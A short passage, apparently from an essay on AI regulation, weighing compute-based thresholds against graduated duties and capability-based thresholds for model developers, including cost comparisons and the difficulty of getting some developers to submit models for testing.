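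AI Frontiers objects that thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", because a developer that crosses one faces all the duties at once. Graduated duties would make the increase smaller. A developer just above a low threshold might only have to give its name and submit the model to a free automated test, with audits and detailed safety plans reserved for developers of the most capable models. If the lighter duties cost $20,000 instead of $2 million, they would add 1.4% to the cost of a run at 10^24, the same percentage that $2 million adds at 10^26.

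A threshold based on what a model can do would target the danger better than one based on computation or revenue. It would cover a very capable model distilled by a small company and leave out a harmless one made by a large company. The White House framework reportedly bases its threshold on hacking ability but exempts American open models. Without that exemption, a capability threshold could impose heavy duties on a start-up with little money, so the government would still need to pay for much of the testing.

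A capability test also requires somebody to submit the model, and Moonshot or Audnai could decline to do so. Lowering the threshold would therefore mostly add work for small developers willing to follow the rules, such as a university group that publishes its models under its own name.
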